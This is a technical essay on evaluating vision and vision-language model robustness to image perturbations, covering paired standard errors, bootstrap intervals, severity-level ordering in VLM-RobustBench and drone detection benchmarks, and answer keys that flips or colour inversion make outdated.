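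When results are very uneven, an average is uninformative however it is weighted. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that, at the highest severity on SARD, the YOLOv11 detector still located 85.5% of people in rain but none in low light. Its average over the nine perturbations is 36%, which is of little use to a rescue team that flies either in rain or at dusk.

### Answers that turn wrong and answers that turn right

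Damaging an image can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The accuracy drop is the difference between two rates:

accuracy drop = harmful rate − helpful rate

The harmful rate is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly on clean images and incorrectly on perturbed ones. The helpful rate is the share that change from incorrect to correct. At the low level on MMBench, the harmful rate averages 1.79% and the helpful rate 1.05%. Out of 869 questions, about 16 answers become wrong and nine become right, a net loss of six or seven correct answers.

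At the high level, the rates are 6.33% and 1.78%. The helpful rate also rises with the level, but much less. Some of these improvements are probably lucky guesses.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) report the same split in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, which covers 13 models, 19 perturbations and five severities. On average, 12.04% of answers turned wrong and 4.82% turned right. Both rates are high because they selected 849 questions, from a pool of 4,000, on which perturbations tended to change the answers of three small models. They also compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options. Many answers stayed correct on the damaged image but lost some probability, which accuracy doesn't measure. They interpret the improvements mainly as instability, because stronger damage made more wrong answers appear to improve while also doing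 more harm to the right ones.

Published harmful rates can have different denominators. Saxena and colleagues give 36.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B under strong upsampling in one table and 32.4% in another. The first is apparently a share of the questions the model got right on clean images, and the second a share of all questions. Only the second kind can be used in the formula above. The paper's summary rates for the on/off transforms, 12.27% and 1.63%, also don't match the averages of the seven transforms it lists, which are 6.8% and 1.4%.

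### The standard error of a drop

The harmful rate *h* and the helpful rate *g* are enough to calculate how precise a measured drop *D* is. For each question, let *d* be 1 if the answer turns wrong, −1 if it turns right and 0 if its correctness doesn't change.

1. The mean of *d* is *h* − *g*, which is the drop *D*.
2. The square of *d* is 1 whenever correctness changes, in either direction, so its mean is *h* + *g*.
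3. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, or *h* + *g* − *D*².
4. The standard error of an average over *n* independent questions is the square root of the variance divided by *n*:

SE = √( (*h* + *g* − *D*²) / *n* )

With the low-level MMBench rates and 869 questions, this gives

√( (0.0179 + 0.0105 − 0.0074²) / 869 ) = 0.0057

or 0.57 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so a measured drop of 0.74 points has an interval from about −0.4 to 1.9. A single model's drop of 0.74 in one setting therefore can't be told from zero.

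This is a paired standard error, because it compares two results on each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired version for comparing two language models, and it can also be used to compare a clean run and a perturbed run of one model. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard error of about 1.6 points, and reducing that to 0.57 would take more than seven times as many questions. Pairing helps so much because about 97% of the questions are answered correctly in both runs or incorrectly in both, and those questions add almost nothing to the variance.

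The same calculation for each level uses 869 questions for MMBench and 324 for MMMU-Pro:

| Dataset and level | Turn wrong (%) | Turn right (%) | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low | 1.79 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| MMBench, mid | 3.37 | 1.49 | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| MMBench, high | 6.33 | 1.78 | 4.55 | 0.95 |
| MMMU-Pro, low | 2.16 | 1.74 | 0.42 | 1.10 |
| MMMU-Pro, mid | 3.20 | 2.31 | 0.89 | 1.30 |
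| MMMU-Pro, high | 4.47 | 2.82 | 1.65 | 1.50 |

These are errors for one model in one typical setting. On MMMU-Pro, even the typical high-level drop of 1.65 points is within sampling error. Using all 532 questions would give a standard error of 1.17 points, still too large to distinguish that drop from zero.

Saxena and colleagues call a perturbation benign if it lowers a model's score by no more than 1 point, and 304 of the 378 low-level results on MMBench meet this definition. The 1-point limit is less than two standard errors from zero on MMBench, so many settings near it could fall on either side with a different sample of questions. A perturbation with a true drop of 1.5 points would appear benign about one time in five. The count is fair evidence that most mild perturbations do little harm, but not good evidence about any particular one.

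To compare the robustness of two models, the tester computes *d* for both models on each question, takes the difference, and finds the standard error of the average difference. If the two models' answers change independently, the standard error at the high level on MMBench is about √2 × 0.95, or 1.3 points. It is smaller if both models fail on the same images.

### Fixed random seeds and sampling error

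Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seeds and had the models in the main comparison generate their answers without randomness. They argue that the monotonicity violations they observed therefore reflect true model behaviour and not sampling variance. That is correct for the 869 questions they used, but they drew those at random from 4,329, and another draw would have included other photographs, some of them easier to damage.

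*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which is variation in a model's answers to a fixed question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Fixed seeds remove only the prediction noise. If one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, the second isn't reliably better, even if each model would repeat its own answers on every run.

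Using more questions reduces data noise. At the low-level rates, using all 4,329 MMBench questions would give a standard error of about 0.26 points, small enough to distinguish a drop of 0.74 points from zero. This would take five times as much computation.

### Bootstrap intervals

There is no equally simple formula for mCE, mean RCE or an average over many settings. The bootstrap estimates their precision by resampling the results the tester already has:

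1. For each question, save whether the model was right on the clean image, without the image and in every perturbed setting.
2. Draw 869 questions from the 869 at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Each question brings all its results with it.
3. Compute the score on this new set.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the scores is a 95% interval.

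The bootstrap is paired because it keeps each question's results together. To compare two models, the tester uses the same draw for both. mCE also needs the reference model's results, because that model's errors are estimates too. A single accuracy drop doesn't need the bootstrap, which Miller considers worthwhile only for complicated scores or sampling schemes.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani resample whole images 1,000 times and publish an interval for the recall in each condition. YOLOv11's recall on clean SARD images is 0.891, with an interval from 0.870 to 0.910. In the heaviest rain it is 0.855, with an interval from 0.833 to 0.877. Both conditions use the same images, so an interval for the drop itself would probably be narrower than the two separate intervals suggest. Their slight overlap therefore doesn't show that the drop could be zero.

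When a detector finds nobody, every resample also gives a recall of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that this happens by construction. Even if a detector misses all 1,097 people in the SARD test set, a true recall of up to about 0.3% is still plausible, assuming the misses are independent.

Confidence intervals are too narrow when the calculation treats related questions or images as independent. Neighbouring video frames in SARD are almost identical, so its 862 test images hold less information than 862 separate photographs. Miller found that allowing for related questions can make a standard error more than three times as large. For video, resampling whole clips instead of frames corrects the problem.

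An interval computed over images also doesn't account for differences between training runs. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 three times with different seeds and measured recalls of 0.184, 0.200 and 0.234 at the mildest level of low light. The interval for the first run extends only to 0.212, which is below the third run's recall.

### The worst of 133 settings

The largest of many measured drops tends to exaggerate the true drop, because each measurement includes some error and the largest is likely to be one that error increased. If none of the 133 settings did any harm and each drop had an independent standard error of 0.57 points, the largest measured drop would still be about 1.5 points on average. With MMMU-Pro's standard error of 1.10 points, it would be about 2.9, roughly half of the 5.6-point worst case that the paper reports for both Molmo2 models. The settings share questions,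 so their errors aren't independent and this exaggeration is somewhat smaller.

This matters little on MMBench, where upsampling is the worst setting for every model, a pattern unlikely to be due to chance. For most models, upsampling is also clearly more harmful than elastic distortion. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-14B lost 9.6 points under zoom blur and 9.3 under both upsampling and elastic distortion. That difference is one question out of 324, so choosing zoom blur as the worst case is close to arbitrary.

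A tester can avoid the exaggeration by choosing the worst setting on half of the questions and measuring its drop on the other half. Worst-case drops are still not comparable between tests, because adding perturbations can only raise the maximum.

### Thresholds for detectors

A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and the tester has to decide how high the score must be for the box to count. With a low threshold, the detector finds more people but raises more false alarms. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used clean validation images to choose the threshold that best balanced finding people against avoiding false alarms for each detector and dataset, and kept it for all 27 perturbed conditions. On SARD, the threshold was 0.30 for YOLOv11, 0.60 for RT-DETR and 0.96 for Faster R-CNN.

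Choosing a new threshold for each condition would give higher scores, but it would require labelled images from that condition, and a drone crew has none when smoke drifts across a search area. It could also make a detector look robust only because the tester had lowered its threshold in smoke.

A fixed threshold can exaggerate a failure, because a detector may still score people above the background but below the threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani check for this with mAP<sub>50</sub>, which combines precision (the share of counted boxes that contain a person) and recall over all thresholds. In medium rain on HERIDAL, RT-DETR keeps 27% of its clean recall but 60% of its clean mAP<sub>50</sub>, so part of the loss in recall comes from the threshold. In the strongest low light, mAP<sub>50</sub> is at most 0.010 for every detector on both datasets, so no threshold would recover the missed people.

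Recall alone can also make a condition look milder than it is. Under the strongest water glare on SARD, Faster R-CNN still detects 63% of the people, but its false alarms rise from 33 to 655 and its precision falls from 97% to 51%.

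## Whether a higher level is a harder test

The labels easy, medium and hard imply that a higher level of one perturbation lowers accuracy more than a lower level, and that the same level is about equally hard for every perturbation. Published results can test both claims. The first can be true even if the second is false. For example, every perturbation might get harder from level to level while the strongest compression still lowers accuracy less than the mildest blur.

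### How often the order fails

Saxena and colleagues tested the first claim on the nine models in their main comparison. For each model and each of the 42 perturbations, they took the accuracy drops at the low, mid and high levels. If a drop is smaller than the one at the level below, the three drops contain a monotonicity violation. Each dataset gives 9 × 42 = 378 sets of three drops:

| Dataset | Sets with a violation | Mean rank correlation |
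|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 30.2% | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.1% | 0.34 |

The rank correlation is 1 if the drops rise at both steps and −1 if they fall at both. It is 0.5 if two neighbouring levels have swapped places and −0.5 for the two remaining orders.

Three different drops can appear in six orders, only one of which rises throughout. If the order were random, 83% of sets would therefore violate monotonicity, and the mean correlation would be zero. Both datasets have fewer violations and a higher mean correlation than that. But the MMMU-Pro figures are almost exactly what one would get if two thirds of the sets were in random order and the other third always rose, which would give a violation rate of 2/3 × 5/6 = 56% and a mean correlation of 0.33. Other mixtures could produce the same figures, but the figures suggest that the level is a poor guide to difficulty for many of the perturbations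 on this dataset.

The paper defines a violation in two ways. Equal drops don't count in the text, but they do in the caption of the table of rates, which includes every set in which the drop "does not strictly increase". For example, InternVL3.5-4B lost 7.3 points on solarised MMBench images at both the low and mid levels and 14.9 at the high level. If the first two drops are exactly equal, this is a violation only under the caption's definition. Ties should be fairly common on MMMU-Pro, where the scores seem to come from only 324 questions, so the choice of definition could change the rate by several points.

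Violation rates also depend on the number of levels. Scores at five levels can fall in 120 possible orders, and only one of them decreases at every step. In *DRIVE-C*, the model that estimated sensor health from video gave steadily falling estimates for six of 12 perturbations. Random order would produce 0.1 such perturbations on average, so six is good evidence that the levels carry information. Aher reports low light as one of the failures, with an average estimate of 0.426 at level 1, 0.460 at level 3 and 0.171 at level 5. Each level has only ten clips, so the small rise from level 1 to level 3 may be chance.

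### Could the violations be chance?

Saxena and colleagues used fixed seeds, but the violations could still be due to chance, because the choice of questions still adds error. On MMMU-Pro, this error is large compared with the differences between levels. The mean drop rises by 0.47 points, from 0.42 at the low level to 0.89 at the mid level, while the standard error of a typical low-level drop is about 0.9 points with all 532 questions and 1.1 with 324.

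A violation compares two perturbed copies with each other, so the clean score cancels out. What matters is how many questions the model gets right on one copy and wrong on the other. The paper doesn't give this number, but its other figures set limits on it. On average, 3.90% of answers change between right and wrong when the image goes from clean to low, and 5.51% when it goes from clean to mid. If every answer that changes at low also changes at mid, the two levels disagree on 5.51 − 3.90 = 1.61% of the questions. If none of them does, they disagree on 5.51 + 3.90 = 9.41%. With 324 questions, the standard error of the gap is therefore between

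√(0.0161 / 324) = 0.70 points and √(0.0941 / 324) = 1.70 points

Even the smaller figure is larger than the gap of 0.47.

The same limits give an estimate of how many violations sampling error alone would produce. If the true drop of every perturbation rose by the average amounts, from 0.42 to 0.89 to 1.65 points, and errors were normally distributed, between 37% and 68% of the sets would still contain a violation. The reported 56.1% lies inside this range, so sampling error could account for all of it. For MMBench, which has more questions and wider gaps, the same calculation gives only 1% to 13%, well below the reported 30.2%.

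The remaining MMBench violations need not be real reversals. A few perturbations account for much of the average rise, while others barely get harder. Under JPEG compression, for example, the Qwen3-VL models' mean drops at the three levels are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.31 points, and the rise from 0.27 to 0.31 is about one more wrong answer from one of the three models. When the true drops are equal, sampling error alone puts them out of order about five times in six. If the true drops were equal in 36% of the sets, those sets alone would produce a violation rate of 30%.

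The label "hard" misleads if a higher level is really easier, but it is only uninformative, and does little damage, if compression is equally harmless at all three levels. The tester can often distinguish these cases with the paired bootstrap described earlier, keeping each question's results at the three levels together, drawing 10,000 resamples, and recording which neighbouring levels are out of order in each.

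If the low drop exceeds the mid drop in at least 97.5% of the draws, the reversal is probably real. If it does so in at most 2.5%, the order is probably right. The tester can report anything in between as undetermined instead of counting it as a violation. The 378 sets contain 756 neighbouring pairs, so about 19 would pass as reversals by chance if the two levels in every pair were equally hard. A tester who wants to say which particular perturbations are reversed therefore needs a stricter limit than 97.5%.

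The test accounts for the choice of questions but not for randomness in the perturbations, such as the pattern of specks or swapped pixels. Rerunning the perturbations with a second seed would show how much this randomness affects the results.

### Answers that improve at a higher level

MMMU-Pro has more violations than MMBench partly because answers that turn right cancel more of the damage there. The shares of answers that turn wrong and that turn right both grow with the level:

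| Step | Increase in answers that turn wrong (points) | Increase in answers that turn right (points) | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low to mid | 1.58 | 0.44 | 28% |
| MMBench, mid to high | 2.96 | 0.29 | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro, low to mid | 1.04 | 0.57 | 55% |
| MMMU-Pro, mid to high | 1.27 | 0.51 | 40% |

The nine models answer about 64% of the MMMU-Pro questions wrongly on clean images, compared with 12% on MMBench. MMMU-Pro therefore has many more wrong answers that can turn right when the images are damaged, either by luck or because the damage removes something misleading. When these new right answers offset over half of the extra harm between two levels, a small sampling error can reverse the levels' order.

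Sui and colleagues found the same pattern over five levels. Stronger damage improved some initially wrong answers but harmed the initially right ones more. Across all their perturbed images, 23% of the answers that were right on clean images turned wrong, and 10% of those that were wrong turned right. They also found that some answers turned wrong at one level and were right again at a higher one, which they call a transient loss.

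A designer can reduce the cancellation by checking the order of the levels only on questions that the model answers correctly on clean images. This excludes lucky guesses on questions that the model initially got wrong. The order can still fail, because the model may miss a question at one level and answer it correctly at a higher one.

### The glass-blur reversal

At least one violation in VLM-RobustBench is too consistent to be chance. Glass blur does less harm as its level rises, and not only to the InternVL3.5 models. These are the drops on MMBench, in percentage points:

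| Models | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, mean of three | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| InternVL3.5, mean of three | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

The drop is smaller at mid than at low for eight of the nine models. The exception is Molmo2-8B, which loses 6.3 points at low and 6.7 at mid. On MMMU-Pro the drop is smaller at mid for all nine. The models answer the same questions, so they aren't nine independent trials, but the two datasets contain different images and show the same pattern. In the later version of the paper, Saxena and colleagues still report a drop of about 8 points at the low level on MMBench.

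Solarisation is a less certain case. The Qwen3-VL models' mean drop is 5.47 points at low, 5.00 at mid and 9.03 at high, which is also a violation. But among the eight models with published figures for both low and mid, the drop shrinks from low to mid for five, grows for two and stays the same for one. The two levels are probably about equally hard, perhaps partly because the low level already inverts the brightest tones and so turns a white background black, as the mid level does.

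The settings for glass blur may explain its reversal. A typical glass-blur program swaps neighbouring pixels at random and smooths the image. The table of settings in VLM-RobustBench lists only the width of the smoothing, which is 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 pixels. If the swapping is the same at every level, a higher level only adds smoothing, which partly hides the scrambled pixels. Smoothing of these widths would leave about 64%, 31% and 22% of ordinary noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Swapped pixels aren't independent noise, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

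The results for plain Gaussian blur fit this explanation, because smoothing alone does less harm than scrambling with light smoothing. Mid-level Gaussian blur has a radius of 1.5 pixels, which is more smoothing than glass blur applies even at the high level, assuming that the two settings measure width in the same way. Yet it isn't among the five most harmful mid-level perturbations for any of the nine models. The fifth most harmful lowers Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 4.1 points, so Gaussian blur can't lower it by more than that, while low-level glass blur lowers it by 7.0. Low-level glass blur also does more harm than mid-level Gaussian blur to the other eight models.

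This explanation is still a hypothesis. Saxena and colleagues promise to release their code, which would show whether the swapping changes from level to level. An experiment could also test the explanation by keeping the smoothing at 0.5 pixels and swapping pixels over longer distances, which should make the drop larger if the explanation is right. The program for ImageNet-C increases the swapping distance along with the smoothing, so a reversal in VLM-RobustBench doesn't imply one in ImageNet-C.

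### Sudden drops and floors

Even when the levels are in the right order, the steps between them can differ greatly in size. Pixelation in VLM-RobustBench shrinks an image to 90% (low), 50% (mid) or 20% (high) of its size and enlarges it again, which leaves blocks about 1.1, 2 and 5 pixels wide. The Qwen3-VL models lose 0.16, 0.35 and 6.06 points at these levels. Each extra pixel of block width lowers the score by about 0.2 points between low and mid, and by 1.9 points, about nine times as much, between mid and high. Somewhere between two and five pixels, the blocks start to hide details that affect the models' answers, but three levels are too few to show where.

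Even with more levels, it's easy to see a threshold that isn't there. Sayem (2026), in *COD10K-C*, tested models that outline camouflaged animals, using eight perturbations at five levels. Sayem reports that two of the models, PFNet and ZoomNet, drop sharply between levels 3 and 4 of blur, and suggests that texture stops being useful to them at that point. These are their scores under motion blur, measured as the overlap between the predicted outline and the true one, from 0 to 1:

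| Model | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFNet | 0.575 | 0.529 | 0.482 | 0.439 |
| ZoomNet | 0.580 | 0.521 | 0.462 | 0.410 |

PFNet loses 0.046 from level 2 to 3 and 0.047 from level 3 to 4. ZoomNet loses 0.059 at each step. The blur grows in equal steps, from 5 to 11 pixels, so these scores fall almost linearly with blur size. The paper gives no level-by-level scores for Gaussian blur, the other kind of blur in the test, so a threshold could exist there.

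Once a model's score reaches zero, it can't be used to test whether higher levels are harder. RT-DETR finds 79.2% of the people in the clean HERIDAL photographs but none at the mildest severity of low light in *AegisBench*. The two stronger severities can't lower its recall any further, so all three tie. On the same photographs, Faster R-CNN's recall does fall with each level, from 45.1% at the mildest severity to 11.0% at the middle one and zero at the strongest.

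### The same level across types

The second claim, that one label means similar difficulty for every perturbation, fails more clearly. Smoke and dust in *AegisBench* are a good test because they resemble each other so closely. The program makes both with the same formula for haze,

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*)

where *J* is the light from the scene, *t* is the share of it that reaches the camera, and *A* is the light that the haze adds. At the strongest severity, about a quarter of the scene's light gets through in both cases. The contrast of the whole image, measured by how much the brightness varies, is 0.0475 for smoke and 0.0489 for dust. Recall is very different:

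| Detector and dataset | Smoke | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, SARD | 0.391 | 0.058 |
| YOLOv11, HERIDAL | 0.407 | 0.104 |
| RT-DETR, SARD | 0.319 | 0.050 |
| RT-DETR, HERIDAL | 0.320 | 0.071 |
| Faster R-CNN, SARD | 0.303 | 0.160 |
| Faster R-CNN, HERIDAL | 0.148 | 0.098 |

Dust lowers recall more than smoke in all 18 comparisons that Vinaykumar and Kamasani made, with three detectors, two datasets and three severities. They don't know why. The dust differs from the smoke in colour (brown instead of grey), in how its density varies over the image, and in having coarse grains near the lens. The grains may also make the contrast figures misleading, because they add variation in brightness unrelated to the scene. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest swapping only the colours to measure how much of the difference in recall comes from colour.

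No single correction would make smoke and dust equally hard for every detector. On SARD, YOLOv11 finds almost seven times as many people in smoke as in dust, while Faster R-CNN finds about twice as many. If the designer thinned the dust until it was as hard as smoke for Faster R-CNN, it would probably still be harder than smoke for YOLOv11.

Scores can differ more between perturbation types than between levels. On SARD, YOLOv11's recall is 0.184 at the mildest severity of low light, but ranges from 0.391 to 0.855 at the strongest severity of rain, glare, floodwater, smoke and motion blur. In *COD10K-C*, the mildest motion blur lowers PFNet's score by 0.056, twice as much as fog does on average across its five levels.

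The 1.6-point drop given earlier for high-level darkening, compared with 8.1 points for low-level glass blur, is uncertain. Another table by Saxena and colleagues gives the Qwen3-VL models a drop of 3.99 points from the same darkening, but only about 3.1% of their answers changed from right to wrong, and a drop can't be larger than that share. Across all nine models, about 4.2% of answers changed from right to wrong under high-level darkening, so the true average drop is at most 4.2 points, which is still only about half the drop from low-level glass blur.

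Glass blur is an extreme case, but the labels also misorder many other pairs. The paper gives the Qwen3-VL models' drops for nine perturbations at all three levels. There are 72 ways to pair one perturbation at low with a different one at mid, and in 25 of them the low one causes the larger drop. When low is paired with high instead, the low one causes the larger drop in 12 of 72. Both counts would be around 36 if the labels were unrelated to difficulty across types, so the labels are informative. But a reader who assumes that any mid-level perturbation is harder than any low-level one of a different type will be wrong about a third of the time. The nine perturbations include several that Saxena and colleagues picked out as important, so the share could differ for the full set of 42.

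### When the levels are ordered on average

In VLM-RobustBench, the average drop rises with each level on both datasets, and so does the share of results that drop by more than 3 points. On MMBench, that share is 7% of the 378 results at the low level, 18% at mid and 45% at high. On MMMU-Pro, it is 7%, 15% and 22%. A perturbation picked at random from the 42 is therefore more likely to do noticeable harm at a higher level. This makes the levels useful for a tester who doesn't know what kind of damage to expect and wants to try a wide range.

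Comparisons between models at the same level are also still sound. Two models tested at the low level are given identical images, and the one whose score drops less is more robust to them, whatever the level is called. Comparing failures at different levels is riskier. A model that fails an easy set may not be weaker than one that fails only a hard set, because the first may have failed on glass blur and the second on darkening.

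For a known perturbation, the drops at its three levels are a better guide than the label or the average. On the perturbation that matches frosted or dirty glass in front of a camera, Gemma 3 loses 10.7 points at the low level and 5.5 at the high level. A team that expects such glass would miss the larger drop if it ran only the high level as the assumed worst case.

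## Whether the correct answer survives the perturbation

An accuracy drop shows a weakness in the model only if the original answer is still correct and the perturbed image still contains the evidence for it. If a program mirrors a photograph of a dog to the left of a cat, the answer to "Which animal is on the left?" changes. Heavy noise can make a number plate unreadable. A handwritten 5 with specks in its gaps may look as much like an 8 as a 5. An answer key written for the clean images does not reflect these changes.

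### Flips and inverted colours

The on/off transforms in VLM-RobustBench are a good place to look for changed answers. These are the averages that Saxena and colleagues report for their nine main models:

| Transform | MMBench drop (points) | MMBench answers that turn wrong (%) | MMMU-Pro drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip (upside down) | 10.3 | 12.4 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 12.1 | 1.4 |
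| Horizontal flip (mirror image) | 6.9 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Equalisation (spreads out the tones) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are strongly biased towards upright pictures, and that perception questions depend on absolute colours. But they kept the questions and answer key unchanged, and they describe no step for removing questions about direction or colour. A model that correctly calls a red car cyan after the colours are inverted is therefore marked wrong.

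How much of the drop this explains depends on how many questions have a new answer. Suppose a horizontal flip changes the answer to a share *q* of them, and a model reads the mirrored image as well as the original. Let *a* be its accuracy and *b* the share of these questions on which it picks the old answer by mistake. The old key then produces a drop of

*q* × (*a* − *b*)

even though the model has no weakness. The nine models average 88% on clean MMBench images, so *b* is at most 12%. If the answer changes for 2% of the questions, the key alone costs 1.5 to 1.8 points, about a quarter of the measured 6.9. At 4% it explains about half the drop, and at 8%, or 70 of the 869 questions, roughly all of it. The paper doesn't count such questions, so even the last case is possible.

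Swapping the colour channels changes many colours, as colour inversion does, but it turned only 4.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 12.1% for inversion. Even if all of that 4.5% came from colour questions, such questions would account, as a rough limit, for little more than a third of the answers that inversion turned wrong. The true share may be somewhat higher because inversion, unlike channel swapping, also exchanges black and white.

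Differences between models are also evidence of a real weakness. The vertical flip turned 15.7% of InternVL3.5-4B's answers wrong, 3.3 points more than the average, although the model has below-average clean accuracy. An outdated answer key should lower every model's score by about the same amount, so the extra loss probably comes from the model.

Labelling each of the 869 questions by what its answer depends on (left and right, above and below, colour, written text or none of these) and computing the score drop for each group would settle most of this. Suppose 70 questions depend on left and right. If the horizontal flip lowers the score by 74 points on those and 1 point on the other 799, the total drop is 6.9 points, nearly all of it because the answer key no longer matches the flipped images. A drop of 10 points on the 70 and 6.6 on the rest would give the same total, but it would mean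 the models do have trouble with mirrored images.

The vertical flip is a control because it leaves left and right unchanged. If accuracy on left/right questions falls sharply under the horizontal flip but not under the vertical one, the likely cause is that the horizontal flip changed the correct answers. The tester can then swap "left" and "right" in the answer key and rescore the models.

Saxena and colleagues report drops by question category, averaged over the perturbations. The largest on MMBench, 5.3 points, is for questions about image style. A perturbation can easily change the correct answer to these questions. For example, turning a colour photograph grey makes it a black-and-white photograph. The paper doesn't break down the drops for the flips or the inversion by question category.

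The flips and the inversion are three of the 133 settings and account for about 8% of the total accuracy drop on MMBench. Leaving them out would lower the average drop from about 2.5 points to 2.4. The conclusions about orientation and colour depend on them much more than the average does.

A perturbation can also change the correct answer at one level and not at another. The benchmark's hue shift rotates colours by 10, 40 or 90 degrees around the colour wheel. A red car stays red at the low level but turns orange at the middle level and yellow-green at the high level. At the high level, a question about the car's colour measures whether the model sticks to an answer that is now wrong.

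### Evidence that has disappeared

Designers can avoid unreadable images by limiting the strongest level. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C's noise, and Gushchin and colleagues keep even level 5 in REALIS recognisable. But images can still become unrecognisable when transformations within that limit are combined. With the bell curve assumed earlier, about 47% of REALIS's five-step chains would contain at least two transformations at level 4 or 5. Designers who stack perturbations therefore have to inspect the finished images.

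Upsampling is the most harmful perturbation in VLM-RobustBench. The average drop on MMBench is 3.2 points at 1.5 times the original size, 15.7 at three times and 30.7 at six times. It is unclear why the drops are so large, since enlarging a picture by interpolation removes almost no information and many models shrink large images again before analysing them. Shrinking the picture to 15% of its size, which discards most of its detail, lowers the Qwen3-VL models' scores by only 4.9 points.

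Saxena and colleagues attribute the damage to interpolation artefacts that disrupt the small patches in which these models process an image. Another possibility is that the program crops the enlarged picture back to its original size, which would leave 44%, 11% and 3% of the area at the three levels and often remove the object in question. This is a guess, because the paper's table of settings lists only the enlargement factors. Checking the code or a few dozen of the enlarged images would settle it.

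A better model's success can prove that the evidence for the correct answer survived the perturbation. On the hardest processed images in REALIS, the best conventional off-the-shelf detector that Gushchin and colleagues tested had a ROC AUC of 0.550, barely above guessing. The best detector trained on REALIS reached 0.752 on the same images. The images must therefore contain usable evidence that the first detector missed. Failure by every detector wouldn't prove that the evidence is gone, because the detectors may all be poor.

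### When the true answer cannot change

Blur can make a recognisable dog look as if it might be a cat, but it can't turn a photograph into a generated image. The correct answer in AI-image detection stays the same because it depends on where the picture came from. However, lost evidence is harder to notice, since a generated dog can remain recognisable after compression has erased the faint traces that showed it was generated. REALIS requires images to remain recognisable, but this doesn't protect the evidence that a detector needs.

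Gushchin and colleagues report, however, that even mild processing sharply lowers performance in REALIS, largely because detectors classify more real photographs as generated. Lost traces don't seem to be the main problem here, since they would mostly cause detectors to miss more fakes. The false alarms suggest that detectors mistake signs of processing for signs of generation, which is a genuine weakness.

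Neural compression also makes it harder to define a real image. It stores a compact description of a photograph and uses a neural network to rebuild the pixels, so some of the fine texture may be generated by the network and absent from the original. The tester has to decide whether the result still counts as a photograph before marking a detector's answer wrong.

### Ambiguous images

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, a benchmark from June 2026, deliberately perturbs images to make their labels uncertain, in order to test methods that learn from unreliable data. In one example, specks fill the open curves of an MNIST 5 until it resembles an 8. In another, a photograph of a dog loses contrast until only a cat-like silhouette is left.

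The labels come from models. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, four models look at each perturbed image, and each assigns a probability to every class. The program averages them:

*p̄* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>4</sub>) / 4

An image might end up as 60% dog and 40% cat. The noise rate is how often the models' labels disagree with the original one, and across the 45 CIFAR-10 settings it ranges from 8.3% to 75.0%. Some of this disagreement exists before any damage. A second version of the dataset therefore keeps only images that all four models classify correctly when clean:

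| Perturbation and severity | Noise rate, all images (%) | Noise rate, images all four models got right when clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, 1 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| Pixelation, 1 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Elastic distortion, 3 | 17.4 | 10.1 |
| Snow, 3 | 19.4 | 12.5 |
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 21.5 | 14.4 |

In the frost set, at least 72% of the disagreement comes from images that one or more models got wrong before the frost was added. A tester who looked only at the frosted images would attribute this disagreement to the frost.

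Disagreement between models doesn't prove that an image is ambiguous. Strong noise on CIFAR-10 tends to make models label images from many classes "frog", and blur tends to make them choose "cat". A noisy lorry that four models label a frog may still look like a lorry to a person. Using models to decide which images are fair tests of other models would hide any weakness they share.

The benchmark, called CILN, compares its label probabilities with those in CIFAR10-H, a collection of human labels for CIFAR-10 images. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between them is 0.13 for mild frost, 0.25 for mild Gaussian noise and 0.65 for moderate glass blur. But the people who labelled the images for CIFAR10-H saw clean versions, so the comparison can't show what they would see in the damaged ones.

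### What people can still recognise

*Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three image classifiers on twelve kinds of distortion. People were more robust to nearly all of them. Networks trained on a particular distortion beat people on it but did poorly on others. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people and found that the best models now did better than people on most of the datasets.

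Both studies showed each image for only 200 milliseconds, as Shen and colleagues did later. Such a brief glimpse makes the comparison with a network that processes the image in a single pass fairer. But it is unsuitable for checking an answer key, because a person may need several seconds to read a mirrored sign or find an object in heavy noise. A designer who used these scores would discard images that people could answer correctly with more time.

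People can also judge whether an altered object is still the same thing. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to 90 objects and altered each one in up to 20 steps. Thirty people made 2,400 judgments on 800 pairs of originals and altered copies, rating from 1 to 7 whether the same name could apply to both. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most of the five models tested still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

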